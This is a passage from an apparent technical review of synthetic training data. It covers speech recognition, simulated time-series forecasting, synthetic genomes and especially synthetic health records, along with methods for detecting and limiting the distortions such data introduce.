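The last three columns count errors per 100 words spoken. Added words account for 21.8 points of the 26.4-point difference between the real and synthetic calls. Kumar and colleagues blame small faults in the synthetic sound, such as glitches and unnatural rhythm. Ordinary training rewards the model for each correct next word, even where the sound is faulty, so the model learns to write fluent text that the audio doesn't support. To test this, they used a form of reinforcement learning that rewards the accuracy of whole transcripts, and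 added words fell by two thirds.

This is good evidence that the training method matters, but weaker evidence that the faults cause the added words. The recogniser was already adding 42 words per 100 before it was trained on any synthetic calls, and that training lowered the number. Another explanation fits the result at least as well. The synthetic calls may lack features of real calls, such as pauses and line noise, so the recogniser may not learn from them when to write nothing.

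Other experiments also point to missing noise and variety. *An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) trained air traffic control speech recognisers on real recordings mixed with 30% synthetic ones. The error rate on real recordings was 21.9% when the synthetic speech had realistic interference, 25.7% when it was clean, and 25.1% when it had fewer voices and accents. *Synthetic Twins* (2026) changed synthetic Turkish recordings step by step to match real ones. Matching the speaker partly reproduced which sentences were hard, while matching the recording channel and noise changed the overall level of error.

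Testing on synthetic data can miss most of the errors a model makes on real data. In *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026), a speech recogniser trained on synthetic children's voices had an error rate of 2.1% on synthetic test clips and 16.4% on recordings of real children. A recogniser trained on real recordings had an error rate of 8.8% on the same children.

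### Forecasters that have never seen a real series

Time series provide the best evidence that synthetic data can replace real data. In *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone*, Oreshkin, Jauhari and colleagues (2026) trained forecasting networks on about a billion simulated series and no real ones. Their simulator has no source data and instead uses a standard family of equations called SARIMA, in which each value depends on recent values, values one season earlier and random shocks.

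Picking the coefficients of these equations at random produces useless series. For example, if each value were 1.1 times the one before, the series would grow almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Oreshkin and colleagues therefore draw coefficients only from the range in which the effect of a shock dies away. The simulator then combines series with different cycles, such as daily and weekly ones, and adds spikes and bursts.

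They tested the networks, without further training, on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of real series from fields such as energy, sales and transport. The networks beat several recent models pretrained on large collections of series. They also beat strong statistical methods, including AutoARIMA, a program that fits the same family of equations to each real series separately. Results were mixed on the M-Series benchmarks, which include many short, regular series from business and economics, and AutoARIMA remained very strong there. *TempoPFN* (2025), which learned from about 10 million synthetic series, also matched or exceeded several leading models on GIFT-Eval.

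These simulations work even though nobody fitted them to the series they are meant to predict. The two-state patient from earlier shows how. Real patients stay in the same state from one day to the next with probability 0.9. One generator gives every patient a probability of 0.8. Another gives half its patients 0.8 and the other half 0.9. The table shows the predicted probability that a patient will stay in the same state tomorrow, from a sequence model that has learned each generator's data perfectly.

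| Patient's history so far | Model trained on the uniform generator | Model trained on the varied generator | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days, 1 change | 80% | 86% | 90% |
| 100 days, 10 changes | 80% | 90% | 90% |

The model trained on varied data can infer the kind of patient from the history. After 100 days, the observed changes are 39 times more probable for a patient with a probability of 0.9 than for one with 0.8. Even if only one in ten synthetic patients had the real probability of 0.9, the forecast would be 88%. So the model can learn nearly the right p(y | h) even when the generator's mix of patients is badly wrong, as long as some synthetic patients behave like the real ones and the history is long enough to identify the kind of patient.

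This probably also explains how the networks can beat AutoARIMA. AutoARIMA chooses an equation from a single series, which may be short and noisy, whereas the networks have learned from a billion series which patterns tend to continue.

Variety in the synthetic series helps only if it includes the behaviour of the real series. Oreshkin and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which models trained only on synthetic series did clearly worse than models trained on real ones, so the simulator's design matters a lot. Simulation may not be necessary. *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer trained on openly available data can match recent forecasters that rely on proprietary synthetic data.

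### Synthetic genomes

Most of the human genome is the same in everyone, so genetic datasets usually record only the sites where people differ. Kenneweg, Dandinasivara and colleagues (2025), in *Generating synthetic genotypes using diffusion models*, trained generators on two such datasets. One, from the 1000 Genomes Project, covers 2,504 people from 26 populations. The other covers about 10,400 Dutch people, some of whom have the nerve disease ALS. The researchers compressed the variants in each gene into at most eight numbers and built four diffusion models that used different types of neural network.

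They then trained classifiers on the synthetic records to predict a person's population or whether the person had ALS, and tested them on real people. Their score is the *recovery rate*, the accuracy after synthetic training as a percentage of the accuracy after real training. Here are the results for a transformer classifier:

| Network inside the generator | Recovery rate, population | Recovery rate, ALS |
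|---|---|---|
| Fully connected and convolutional combined | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| Fully connected | 63.0% | 93.4% |
| Convolutional | 16.2% | 66.1% |
| Transformer | 8.4% | 69.3% |

On the population task, the same classifier recovered 85% of its real-data accuracy when trained on one generator's data and 8.4% when trained on another's. The two weakest generators look much better on the ALS task, mostly because random guessing is right 50% of the time there, compared with 4% on the population task. If training on real data gave 85% accuracy on both tasks, a recovery rate of 69.3% on the ALS task would mean 59% accuracy, and 8.4% on the population task would mean 7%.

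Kenneweg and colleagues say convolutional networks do badly because they lack information about position. These networks apply the same filters along the whole genome, although the same number means something different in every gene. The paper doesn't establish why the transformer generator failed. Its scores during training looked good, whereas the fully connected generator produced far more useful data even though its scores barely improved on one of the two measures.

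A high reconstruction score can also hide the loss of rare variants. If 1% of all gene copies carry a variant at some site, about 98% of people have no copy of it, so a program that always outputs "no copies" is about 98% accurate at that site but loses the variant entirely. To avoid this problem, *HELICS* (Abdel-Azim and Lin, 2026) penalises its generator for getting variant frequencies and the correlations between nearby sites wrong. After training on more than 417,000 genomes from the UK Biobank, the generator matched the variant frequencies of an external dataset with an R² of 0.992. As with diagnosis codes, this R² depends mostly on the common variants.

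Synthetic genomes helped most when a classifier had few real ones. With 5% of the real 1000 Genomes training data, the best classifier identified 29% of populations correctly. Adding synthetic genomes raised this to 84%. But the generator had learned from the full training set, so its genomes could pass on much of the information in the other 95%. Such genomes would help a researcher who has no access to the full data, though the result doesn't show that a generator can make up for data nobody has collected.

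### What the fields share and where they differ

Scores computed without real test cases were misleading in several of these fields. The children's speech recogniser looked excellent on synthetic clips, and the biography model's perplexity improved while its predictions got worse. As with health records, synthetic data add little when real data are plentiful. For the bank calls, adding 54 hours of synthetic speech to 54 hours of real speech raised the error rate from 10.8% to 12.6% when both recognisers were trained with the reward for whole transcripts.

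The fields differ in what the synthetic data get wrong. In the bank-call experiment, the words came from real calls and only the sound was synthetic, so the extra errors came from the sound. In text, the words are both the input and the thing to predict, so a model doesn't learn to predict words that drop out of its data, and more words are lost if models keep training on each other's output. A genome generator can produce plausible genomes but assign them to the wrong populations. The forecasting simulators don't copy a source, so they don't copy its errors, and they work because a fairly small family of equations covers much of how sales or electricity use can vary.

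Health records are closest to the genome case, because the generator usually learns from one database and has to reproduce the link between a person and an outcome. The forecasters' approach would be harder to apply to health records, because many patients have only a few recorded visits, which leaves little history to learn from, and no known short list of equations covers the ways people fall ill.

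## How can the distortion and its effects be detected?

Researchers who hold some real records can compare them with the synthetic ones, which can show what the generator got wrong but not whether the error affects predictions. They can also train a model on the synthetic records and check its predictions on real cases. This shows how much the distortion worsens a particular prediction, though it often doesn't reveal the cause.

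### One variable at a time

The simplest tests compare the distribution of a single variable in the real and synthetic data. For a categorical variable, the usual measure is the total variation distance defined earlier. If 40% of real visits are emergencies, 35% are planned and 25% are check-ups, and the synthetic shares are 46%, 34% and 20%, the distance is half of 6 + 1 + 5 percentage points, or 6%.

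For numbers, the usual measure is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance*:

KS = the largest value of |F_r(x) − F_s(x)| over all x

Here F_r(x) is the share of real values at or below x, and F_s(x) is the same share for synthetic values. If 70% of real patients but only 60% of synthetic ones have a blood pressure of 140 or less, the KS distance is at least 0.10. Errors in rare, extreme values barely change the KS distance. If 0.5% of real patients have a reading above 200 and the generator never produces one, but the rest of the distribution is right, the KS distance is only about 0.005, even though the synthetic data omits the patients in most danger.

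Tests on the whole population can also miss errors within groups. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, fitted four generators to a simulated cohort of 50,000 Australian adults, which stood in for real data because its true structure is known. All four roughly reproduced each variable's overall distribution, although two made body mass index and blood pressure vary too little. Errors in categorical variables, such as disease rates, were larger when Kuo and colleagues compared only people living in equally disadvantaged areas.

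### Real against real

Two random samples of real patients also differ a little, so the distance between real and synthetic patients can only be interpreted by comparing it with the distance expected by chance. If two samples of n patients come from the same population, their KS distance exceeds 1.36 × √(2/n) only about 5% of the time. That limit is 0.061 for samples of 1,000 and 0.006 for samples of 100,000. A distance of 0.04 between real and synthetic patients could therefore easily be due to chance in samples of 1,000, but it is clear evidence of distortion in samples of 100,000.

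For measures without such a formula, researchers can estimate a baseline by repeatedly splitting the real data at random into two halves and comparing them. *GEMCo* (2026) compares a stand-in dataset of 86 counselling conversations with 124 real ones using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that stays finite when one dataset lacks a category. The baseline comes from 1,000 random splits of the real conversations into halves of 62. Each conversation stays whole because passages from the same conversation resemble each other. Similarly, all of a patient's visits in health records need to stay in the same half.

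This baseline is too lenient because halves of 62 vary more by chance than groups of 86 and 124. *GEMCo* therefore also draws pairs of groups of those larger sizes from the real conversations, again 1,000 times. Every divergence between the stand-in and the real data was above the 95th percentile of this stricter baseline, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Comparing splits of the real data with each other also provides a baseline for judging how large a difference is. In the Andalusian diabetes cohort, only this baseline showed how far the synthetic curves of diagnoses by age were from the real one.

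### Pairs of variables

To test whether events occur together as often in synthetic data as in real data, researchers compare the correlations between variables or how often two codes appear in the same record. Yang et al. did this using 35 variables to compare their generators of synthetic ECMO patient data. Two of the generators reproduced single variables almost equally well, with KS distances of 0.237 and 0.239. But their total errors in the correlations between variables were 5.9 and 4.0, or typical errors of about 0.17 and a little over 0.1 per correlation.

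Synthetic data can match real data on every pair of variables and still get larger combinations wrong. Suppose half of a hospital's patients take a drug that raises potassium in the blood, and half take a drug that lowers it, independently of each other. Patients who take exactly one of the drugs have an abnormal potassium level, and everyone else has a normal one. Half of all patients then have an abnormal level, and so do half of the patients on each drug, so any two of the three variables look unrelated. A generator that draws each variable independently, with the correct frequency, passes every test on single variables and pairs, but a model trained on its records cannot learn which patients will have an abnormal level.

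MedGAN may be a practical example. Jiang and colleagues compared how often pairs of the 50 most common diagnosis codes occur together, and MedGAN's frequencies were almost the same as the real ones. As described earlier, a random forest could still easily tell its records from real ones. Jiang and colleagues cite the comparison as evidence that GANs like MedGAN fail to capture how codes combine, but for MedGAN it is evidence of the opposite, at least for pairs of common codes. The differences that the random forest detected must lie in rarer codes, larger combinations or some other feature of the records.

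### Changes over time

Tests on single days do not detect the distortion in the two-state patient, but comparing the transitions from day to day does. Comparing the *autocorrelation*, the correlation between a value and an earlier value of the same series, also detects it. From one day to the next, the autocorrelation is 0.8 for real patients and 0.6 for synthetic ones. *CDMT-EHR* (2026) uses both kinds of measure to evaluate a generator of health records, with transitions for categories and autocorrelation for numbers.

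Measures that compare only one-step transitions can miss differences in longer patterns. Suppose half of the real patients stay in the same state each day with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.85, while a generator gives every patient a probability of 0.9. The pooled one-step transitions match exactly, but 40% of real patients go ten days without a change, compared with 35% of synthetic ones.

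Kwon and colleagues tested whether a good score on these measures predicts useful training data. For each of four datasets, they ranked the generators by how useful their records were for prediction tasks whose inputs included the recent past, then compared this ranking with the rankings from two fidelity scores. The average correlation was 0.68 for the score that measures changes within each sequence and 0.40 for the score that ignores time.

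The results behind that average varied widely between datasets. The score for changes within sequences was a much better guide on two datasets (correlations of 0.64 against −0.14, and 0.64 against 0.07), the two scores were equal on a third, and the score that ignores time was better on the fourth (0.93 against 0.69). Each correlation is also imprecise because it is based on at most eight generators.

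Some projects skip these measures. *Federated Timeline Synthesis* (2025) reports code frequencies and correlations but not how often one code follows another. The paper's reasons are that its histories have no marked visits and that the computation would grow exponentially with the length of a history. The second reason is doubtful, because a history of 1,000 codes has 999 pairs of neighbours and about 500,000 ordered pairs in total, which a program can count or sample.

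### Rules that records should obey

When a property of the real data is known in advance, synthetic data can be checked for it without a statistical comparison. One of Kwon and colleagues' datasets contains exactly one record per shop per day, so no shop in the synthetic version should have two records with the same date. On a scale where 1 means no duplicates, data generated by ClavaDDPM scored 0.63 and data generated by REaLTabFormer scored 0.999. Kwon and colleagues calculated these scores before cleaning the data, because sorting the records or filling gaps would hide the errors.

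A score can still mislead. REaLTabFormer scored only 0.001 for putting records in date order, while most others scored about 0.51, roughly what random order would give. But REaLTabFormer had probably generated each shop's days in almost perfect reverse order, which sorting by date fixes completely.

In medicine, physiology supplies rules. Yang et al. used three equations that link blood measurements, including the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation:

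pH = 6.1 + log₁₀ [bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide pressure)]

The results below give the average gap between each recorded value and the value that the equation predicts, for real patients and three generators. Base excess measures the blood's acid–base balance.

| Records | Gap for pH | Gap for base excess | Gap for oxygen saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.083 | 1.61 | 2.72 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 0.087 | 1.38 | 2.23 |
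| Variational autoencoder | 0.093 | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| CTGAN | 0.113 | 4.05 | 3.12 |

Real records do not obey the equations exactly, because of measurement errors and because each value is a median over four hours. Synthetic records should therefore deviate from the equations as much as real ones do. CTGAN clearly breaks the base excess rule. The variational autoencoder follows two of the rules more closely than real records do, which is also a distortion because its records lack some of the real noise.

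Rules catch impossible records, not wrong frequencies. A synthetic population in which nobody ever has a stroke can obey every rule of medicine.

Clinicians can judge plausibility where no written rule exists, but their judgements also need a baseline. Four clinicians gave Yang et al.'s generated trajectories average scores between 3.7 and 4.2 out of 5. They apparently did not rate any real trajectories for comparison. *Privacy-Preserving Generative Modeling and Clinical Validation of Longitudinal Health Records* (2025) has a better design, in which clinicians judge 25 kidney patients without knowing which ones are real. Its "deception rate" is the share of synthetic patients that they judge to be real. This rate is meaningful only when compared with the share of real patients that they judge to be real, because a clinician who accepts 80% of all profiles gives even a useless generator a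 deception rate of 80%.

### A classifier that looks for any difference

Instead of choosing what to measure, researchers can train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones and test it on records it has not seen. This is called a *classifier two-sample test*. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, the accuracy of the best possible classifier is

½ + ½ × TV(p_r, p_s)

The total variation distance between real and synthetic data limits how accurately any classifier can tell them apart, so a classifier's accuracy on new records gives a lower bound on the distortion. If the test has equal numbers of real and synthetic records, an accuracy of 80% means that the distance is at least 60%, apart from chance error in the test.

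Achterberg, Haas and Spruit (2024), in *On the evaluation of synthetic longitudinal electronic health records*, ran this test on records of 18,245 heart patients from MIMIC-IV. They generated synthetic versions with CPAR, an autoregressive model, and DoppelGANger, a GAN. A recurrent network distinguished real from synthetic patients with 83% accuracy for CPAR and 89% for DoppelGANger, so the total variation distances were at least 66% and 78%. The synthetic patients' scores also clustered in a small part of the range that real patients' scores covered, which suggested that the synthetic patients were too alike.

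Achterberg and colleagues stress that a classifier's failure to detect a distortion proves little. The classifier may be too simple, have too few records or lack the information that would reveal the distortion. Comparing accuracies is also risky when the classifiers differ, as they did in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark. Results can vary a lot between runs. Yang et al. report detection accuracies of 0.63 ± 0.12 and 0.69 ± 0.19 for two generators, a difference too small relative to the variation to favor either one.

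Detecting a distortion does not prove that it harms predictions. If a generator rounds every blood pressure reading to an even number, a classifier could easily spot the synthetic patients, but the rounding would hardly change any prediction. To find out what the classifier detected, researchers can read the records with the most extreme scores. If the classifier gives a record a probability c of being real, c / (1 − c) estimates its density ratio (real to synthetic), so these are also the records that the generator produces far too often or too rarely.

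### Is the fault in the order?

Training two classifiers to distinguish real histories from synthetic ones can separate two faults that a single classifier's accuracy does not, which are choosing the wrong events and putting the right events in the wrong order. One classifier receives each history as an unordered collection of events, and the other receives the same events in order. If both are equally accurate, the fault they detect is in which events occur. If the ordered one is clearly more accurate, order or timing is wrong too.

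The table applies this to the two-state patient and gives the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach with the information in each row.

| Information about each patient | 11 days of history | 101 days of history |
|---|---|---|
| The state on one day | 50% | 50% |
| The states on all days, without their order | 62% | About 60% |
| The states on all days, in order | 68% | 92% |

As expected, a single day of data does not distinguish real patients from synthetic ones. The unordered classifier does better than guessing even though the daily frequencies are right, because real patients have longer episodes, which make their totals more extreme. Over 11 days, 35% of real patients never change state, compared with 11% of synthetic ones. An unordered classifier can therefore detect some errors in timing, so an accuracy above 50% does not show that the frequencies of single events are wrong.

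The ordered classifier's advantage is only 6 points for short histories but about 32 points for long ones, so a test on short histories could easily miss the fault.

The two classifiers should be the same kind of model, trained on the same patients, with the events shuffled for one of them. Otherwise the gap between them may only reflect an LSTM's advantage over a random forest. A third classifier that receives the events in order but without their dates can help distinguish wrong order from wrong intervals. If the ordered classifier shows no advantage, researchers can check whether it can detect such faults by training it to tell intact real histories from shuffled ones.

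### Testing the trained model

To test how the distortion affects predictions, researchers compare a model trained on synthetic data and tested on real data (TSTR) with one trained and tested on real data (TRTR). They set aside the real test patients before fitting the generator, so that no information about those patients can reach the synthetic data. The model and its settings must be the same in both cases. Repeating the comparison with several synthetic datasets shows how much the gap in performance varies by chance.

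A small gap means little if the model learns almost nothing even from real data, as with the intensive-care records described earlier. When Achterberg and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital, even the model trained on real records was barely better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.56 with CPAR's records against 0.57 with real ones, and 0.57 with DoppelGANger's records against 0.58 with real ones. They conclude that the synthetic records could replace real ones for this task, although a classifier could easily tell the two apart. They also recommend repeating the test with richer data.

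Many tasks also do not depend much on order. *EBES* (2024) describes experiments that removed the times from sequences of events and then retrained a recurrent network with the events in their original or a shuffled order. Shuffling clearly lowered performance on MIMIC-III and three other datasets, but had less effect than expected on many real datasets. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) cites a similar result for time series, in which rearranging the time steps of every series in the same way barely changed accuracy on about a third of 112 standard datasets. On such a task, a generator could scramble the order of events and still pass a TSTR test. Researchers can check in advance whether a task depends on order by shuffling the real training data and seeing whether the TRTR score falls.

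Testing on synthetic patients instead (TSTS) can be badly misleading. In the prostate cancer experiment by van Breugel and colleagues described earlier, TSTS would have led someone to choose a deep generator for an advantage that did not exist on real patients. The TSTS scores also varied a lot across the ten runs.

### Calibration and subgroups

A calibration curve shows how closely predicted risks match observed outcome rates. Researchers sort the real test patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups, often ten, and plot the average prediction in each group against the share of patients who had the outcome. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal.

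Models with a similar AUROC can have very different calibration curves. In *Toward Valid Generative Clinical Trial Data with Survival Endpoints* (2025), models trained on the output of two existing generators ranked real patients well but predicted their risks less accurately. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) found the same for medical images, where training on synthetic images generally, but not always, led to overestimated risks. In recognizing kidney stones, the model trained on synthetic images was generally more useful for clinical decisions.

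Many studies reduce the curve to its slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model. *Attention-Based Synthetic Data Generation for Calibration-Enhanced Survival Analysis* (2025), by its own account one of the first studies to check synthetic data this way, added synthetic patients to the real records of people with kidney disease. The table shows the slopes at three points in time.

| Training data | First | Second | Third |
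|---|---|---|---|
| Real patients | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Real and synthetic patients | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

The slopes' total distance from 1 fell from 0.42 to 0.35, which the study counts as an improvement. But the synthetic patients raised the slope every time, by 0.08 to 0.13, which improved slopes that had been too low and worsened those already close to 1. A slope can also be 1 when every prediction is wrong. If a model predicts 14% for patients whose true risk is 10% and 24% for those whose true risk is 20%, the slope is 1 but every prediction is 4 points too high. Researchers should therefore also report the average prediction alongside the share of patients who had the outcome.

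Errors in different groups can cancel in the overall calibration curve. Kuo and colleagues trained models to predict heart disease within five years and measured how far each model's calibration slope was from the ideal value of 1. For the whole population, the distance was 0.05 for the model trained on synthetic records from one GAN and 0.07 for the model trained on the original records. Within fifths of the population grouped by neighbourhood disadvantage, the distances were 0.15 to 0.35 for the model trained on synthetic records and 0.04 to 0.08 for the model trained on the original records. Models trained on records from the other three generators were mostly worse, with distances of up to 0.99.

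Subgroup tests need enough real patients. If a group has 200 test patients and 10% of them have the outcome, the observed share has a typical error of about 2 percentage points, so an apparent bias of 3 points could easily be due to chance. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) proposes testing on large synthetic groups when real patients are scarce. This may help when the tested model was trained on real data, but it cannot reveal the generator's own errors, which tend to be largest for small groups.

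### Tracing an error to the generator

Comparing what each model relies on can show where a wrong prediction comes from. The Andalusian study did this by comparing rankings of predictors. Kuo and colleagues compared the sizes of the effects as well, using the *hazard ratio*, the factor by which a risk factor multiplies the rate of heart disease. Three generators broadly preserved the ratios, but their diffusion model greatly exaggerated several. A ranking might have missed this, because multiplying every effect by the same factor leaves the order unchanged.

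Another test varies the share of synthetic records in the training data. Suppose a history is equally common in both datasets, but carries a risk of 15% in the real data and 30% in the synthetic data. The model predicts 15% when trained without synthetic records, and 18%, 21% and 24% when their share is 20%, 40% and 60%. An error that grows steadily with the synthetic share suggests that the generator is the cause, while an error already present without synthetic records has another cause. Researchers should keep the real records fixed and add synthetic ones, because replacing real records also removes information.

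Researchers can test a suspected artefact by removing it from the synthetic data and retraining the model. In the earlier hospital example, the model gave real patients with evenly spaced visits a risk of 98% and everyone else 9%. If the researcher spaces the synthetic visits like real ones and retrains the model, evenly spaced visits no longer predict the disease and the gap between the two groups disappears. This confirms that the model was using the spacing as a shortcut.

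But the predictions for both groups are now about 50%, because the artefact no longer hides the wrong prevalence. Overall calibration gets worse as a result, and a researcher who looked only at the overall score might put the artefact back. The right comparison is between real patients with and without the suspected feature. The wrong prevalence is a separate error, which the odds formula can correct.

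The edit should also apply equally to all classes, as in Xin's audit of reasoning questions, where a language model rewrote both the right and wrong options. Editing only one class can create a new artefact.

### When there are no real data

People who are given synthetic records because they aren't allowed to see the real ones cannot run most of these tests. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the publisher train several generators on the same real data, using different random seeds, and release a dataset from each. A user can then train a model on one dataset and test it on the others. This is stricter than TSTS, because learning a quirk unique to one generator doesn't improve a model's score on data from the others.

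The test cannot reveal errors that the generators share. If the true risk for a history is 30% and three generators give it 14%, 15% and 17%, they agree within 3 points but are all at least 13 points too low. Shared errors are likely because the generators always learn from the same source data and usually have the same design. If a code is too rare for one generator to learn, the others will probably miss it too.

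Users can also check the records against rules and published statistics. Comparing Synthea's records with published rates showed that its patients never got their blood pressure under control. But published figures mostly concern single events in large groups, so they rarely show whether p(y | h) is right. The only strong test is for the holder of the real data to run the finished model on real patients' records and report the scores.

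### Checks that published studies leave out

Miletic and Sariyar counted the kinds of test in the 115 studies of synthetic health data over time that they reviewed.

| Kind of test | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Descriptive statistics, such as means and distributions | 96% |
| Predictions by trained models | 86% |
| Plots and other visual checks | 63% |
| Clinical plausibility | 56% |
| Preservation of statistical relationships, such as regression results | 30% |

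They mention calibration plots and subgroup analyses only as extras in some studies.

*Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (Nafis, Esnaola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 134 peer-reviewed studies of synthetic health data and found that 45% used only statistical comparisons. About half tested the data with a machine-learning model, far fewer than in Miletic and Sariyar's review. Domain experts reviewed the data in only nine studies (7%). Miletic and Sariyar's figure for clinical plausibility, 56%, is much higher partly because it also includes checks such as survival curves. The two reviews also cover different sets of studies, so neither percentage describes the whole field.

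Timing is neglected partly because evaluation tools don't check it. Kwon and colleagues compared eight existing ways of evaluating synthetic tables, and none explicitly checked whether the dates were valid. Outsiders often cannot run the missing checks themselves, because only about a quarter of the studies that Nafis and colleagues reviewed used public data and published their code.

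## What limits the distortion or its effect on predictions?

Researchers can make synthetic records more like real ones, or they can change how the sequence model learns from the synthetic records. Changing the training usually requires some real records, which many users of synthetic data do not have.

### Constraints during generation

A constraint changes the probabilities the generator uses when drawing an event. The simplest kind sets the probability of an impossible event, such as a pregnancy code for a man, to zero and redistributes the removed probability among the possible events. Other constraints determine how a patient changes over time.

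*Train-Only-Constrained LM for Synthetic Clinical Trajectories* (Kord and Hess, 2026) describes a generator of this kind for six biomarkers. For each biomarker at each visit, it produces a level, in fifths from lowest to highest, and a direction of change since the last visit (down, flat or up). A small transformer chooses the levels. The program draws the directions from tables that anyone can read and check. Each biomarker has its own table, which gives the chance of each direction after each previous one, based on counts from the training data.

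A classifier that separates generated patients from the originals had an AUROC of 0.90 without the constraints and 0.50, which is chance, with them. The constraints also lowered the error in the transitions between directions from 0.38 to 0.06, but this improvement was nearly certain because the program draws from the same transitions that the test measures. The classifier may have been too weak to detect much, since it was simple and also scored about 0.5 for a comparison generator that treats each row of data separately.

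The 5,000 "real" patients were simulated. Prediction models trained on these original patients explained 83% of the variation in test patients, while models trained on generated patients explained 62%. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −38 to +96 percentage points, which is too wide to tell whether the loss is large or nil.

As Kord and Hess point out, the constraints also copy any implausible patterns in the training data. The method as they describe it doesn't make directions agree with levels, so a biomarker can rise from the second fifth to the fourth and still get the label "down". Each biomarker's directions also ignore the others', so they would not reflect a drug's effect of lowering two biomarkers together.

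Constraints on synthetic data can come from biology instead of real data. Vanin, Hagar and Glazier (2026), in *Who's afraid of synthetic data?*, propose simulating tissues with physical and biological rules to produce cases that hospitals rarely record, such as early disease. They recommend these cases, which depend on the simulation's assumptions, as a supplement to real data.

### Rewarding whole sequences

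Ordinary step-by-step training never exposes a generator to the consequences of its own early mistakes. Jarrett and colleagues addressed this by training two networks together. One generates a sequence step by step, and the other learns to score each step so that the total score separates real sequences from generated ones. The generator is trained by reinforcement learning, with the scores as its reward. It learns to avoid early events that look plausible but lead to implausible histories, because these lower the total score.

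They tested the method, contrastive imitation, by training a forecasting model on generated sequences and measuring its error on real ones. The table compares contrastive imitation with an ordinary step-by-step generator for forecasts five steps ahead.

| Dataset | Ordinary step-by-step training | Contrastive imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial waves | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Household energy use | 0.270 | 0.251 |
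| Gas sensors | 0.111 | 0.067 |
| Road traffic | 0.248 | 0.239 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-III) | 0.018 | 0.001 |

The gains were clear for the gas-sensor and intensive-care data but small elsewhere. All the sequences had only 24 steps, whereas the average patient history in CEHR-GPT's training data has 148 tokens. Jarrett and colleagues expect their estimates to worsen quickly as sequences grow longer. They also had to start with ordinary training and keep some of it throughout to stabilize learning.

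Later work has applied the same principle to speech recognition, where the reward is easier to define because there is a correct transcript. Kumar and colleagues rewarded the speech recogniser described earlier for the accuracy of whole transcripts, and it made far fewer errors on real calls. A generator of patients has no correct answer to be scored against, so it has to learn the reward as well.

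### Filtering out implausible records

Filtering out faulty records after generation changes the mix of records that remain. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a generator has a 0.5% chance of adding a contradictory code at each step. A visit with 124 codes then has a 46% chance of containing a contradiction, and a visit with 20 codes has a 10% chance. If half the generated visits are of each length and the filter deletes every faulty one, the long visits, which belong to the sickest patients, fall from 50% to 37% of the data.

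Generating replacements separately for each length would restore the balance. Blocking contradictory codes during generation avoids deleting any visits. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a tool for building synthetic datasets, notes that filters can remove difficult, rare and dialect-specific records. It recommends auditing rejected records as well as accepted ones.

Filters that protect privacy can cause a similar shift. In *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026), a filter rejects synthetic records that are too close to a real one and generates replacements. Near-copies are most common where real records are dense, so the filter pushes synthetic records towards rarer combinations. When a generator already roughly matched the real category frequencies, strict filtering made the match worse, and a looser threshold preserved it better.

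Some filters target the distortion itself. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) describes one that thins out the kinds of record that the generator produces too often. Where records are sparse, it keeps only those that a model trained on real data classifies confidently and consistently. The thinning should reduce distortion, but the confidence test may add some. The model was trained on few real examples from sparse regions, so its confidence may be low even for realistic patients with rare conditions, and the filter would then discard their records.

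The filter in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) prioritizes synthetic records that lie close to real ones and real records that lie far from the typical case, and mixes them at 25% real to 75% synthetic. This protects rare findings, but the selected real records no longer reflect how often findings occur in the real data, so a model could overestimate how common the rare ones are.

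### More records for small groups

Some generators can produce synthetic patient records for a chosen group. Bing, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) built one called HealthGen in *Conditional Generation of Medical Time Series for Extrapolation to Underrepresented Populations*. It generates intensive-care measurements over time, together with the pattern of missing values. They trained classifiers on MIMIC-III to identify which patients received each of five treatments.

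| Treatment | AUROC, real training data | AUROC, HealthGen's data |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical ventilation | 0.809 | 0.769 |
| Drugs that raise blood pressure | 0.801 | 0.722 |
| Colloid fluids | 0.751 | 0.664 |
| Crystalloid fluids | 0.613 | 0.574 |
| Ventilation by mask | 0.634 | 0.567 |

HealthGen beat three other generators on every task, but its records were still worse than real ones. On the colloid fluids task, the classifier trained only on real data scored below 0.5 for patients with one type of government insurance, which is worse than guessing. Bing and colleagues then added HealthGen's synthetic patients to the real data until every insurance type was equally common, which raised that group's score significantly without lowering the others'.

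This task was chosen because it showed a gap, which many other tasks and groups did not. Some of the competing generators, which cannot target a group, also raised the group's score, although by less or while lowering another group's score. Part of the improvement may therefore come simply from having more data. HealthGen learned about this group from the same few patients as the classifier did, so it can help mainly by carrying over patterns from other groups, which works only if the groups share those patterns.

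Synthetic patients added to a group also have to preserve the group's outcome rate. Suppose 10 of a group's 100 real patients have an outcome, and a researcher adds 900 synthetic patients, half of them with the outcome. The group's rate in the training data rises from 10% to 46%, and a model will learn that belonging to the group is itself a risk factor.

Another approach is to build a fairness target into the generator. Tarek, Poulain and Beheshti (2024), in *Fairness-Optimized Synthetic EHR Generation for Arbitrary Downstream Predictive Tasks*, trained the generator HALO with a penalty for differences between ethnic groups, then combined its records with real ones to predict deaths. Their main measure was the share of deaths the model correctly predicted in the group where it did worst. On MIMIC-III, this share reached 0.75 with 2,500 real samples and 0.78 with 5,000, higher than with copied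 patient records or ordinary synthetic ones.

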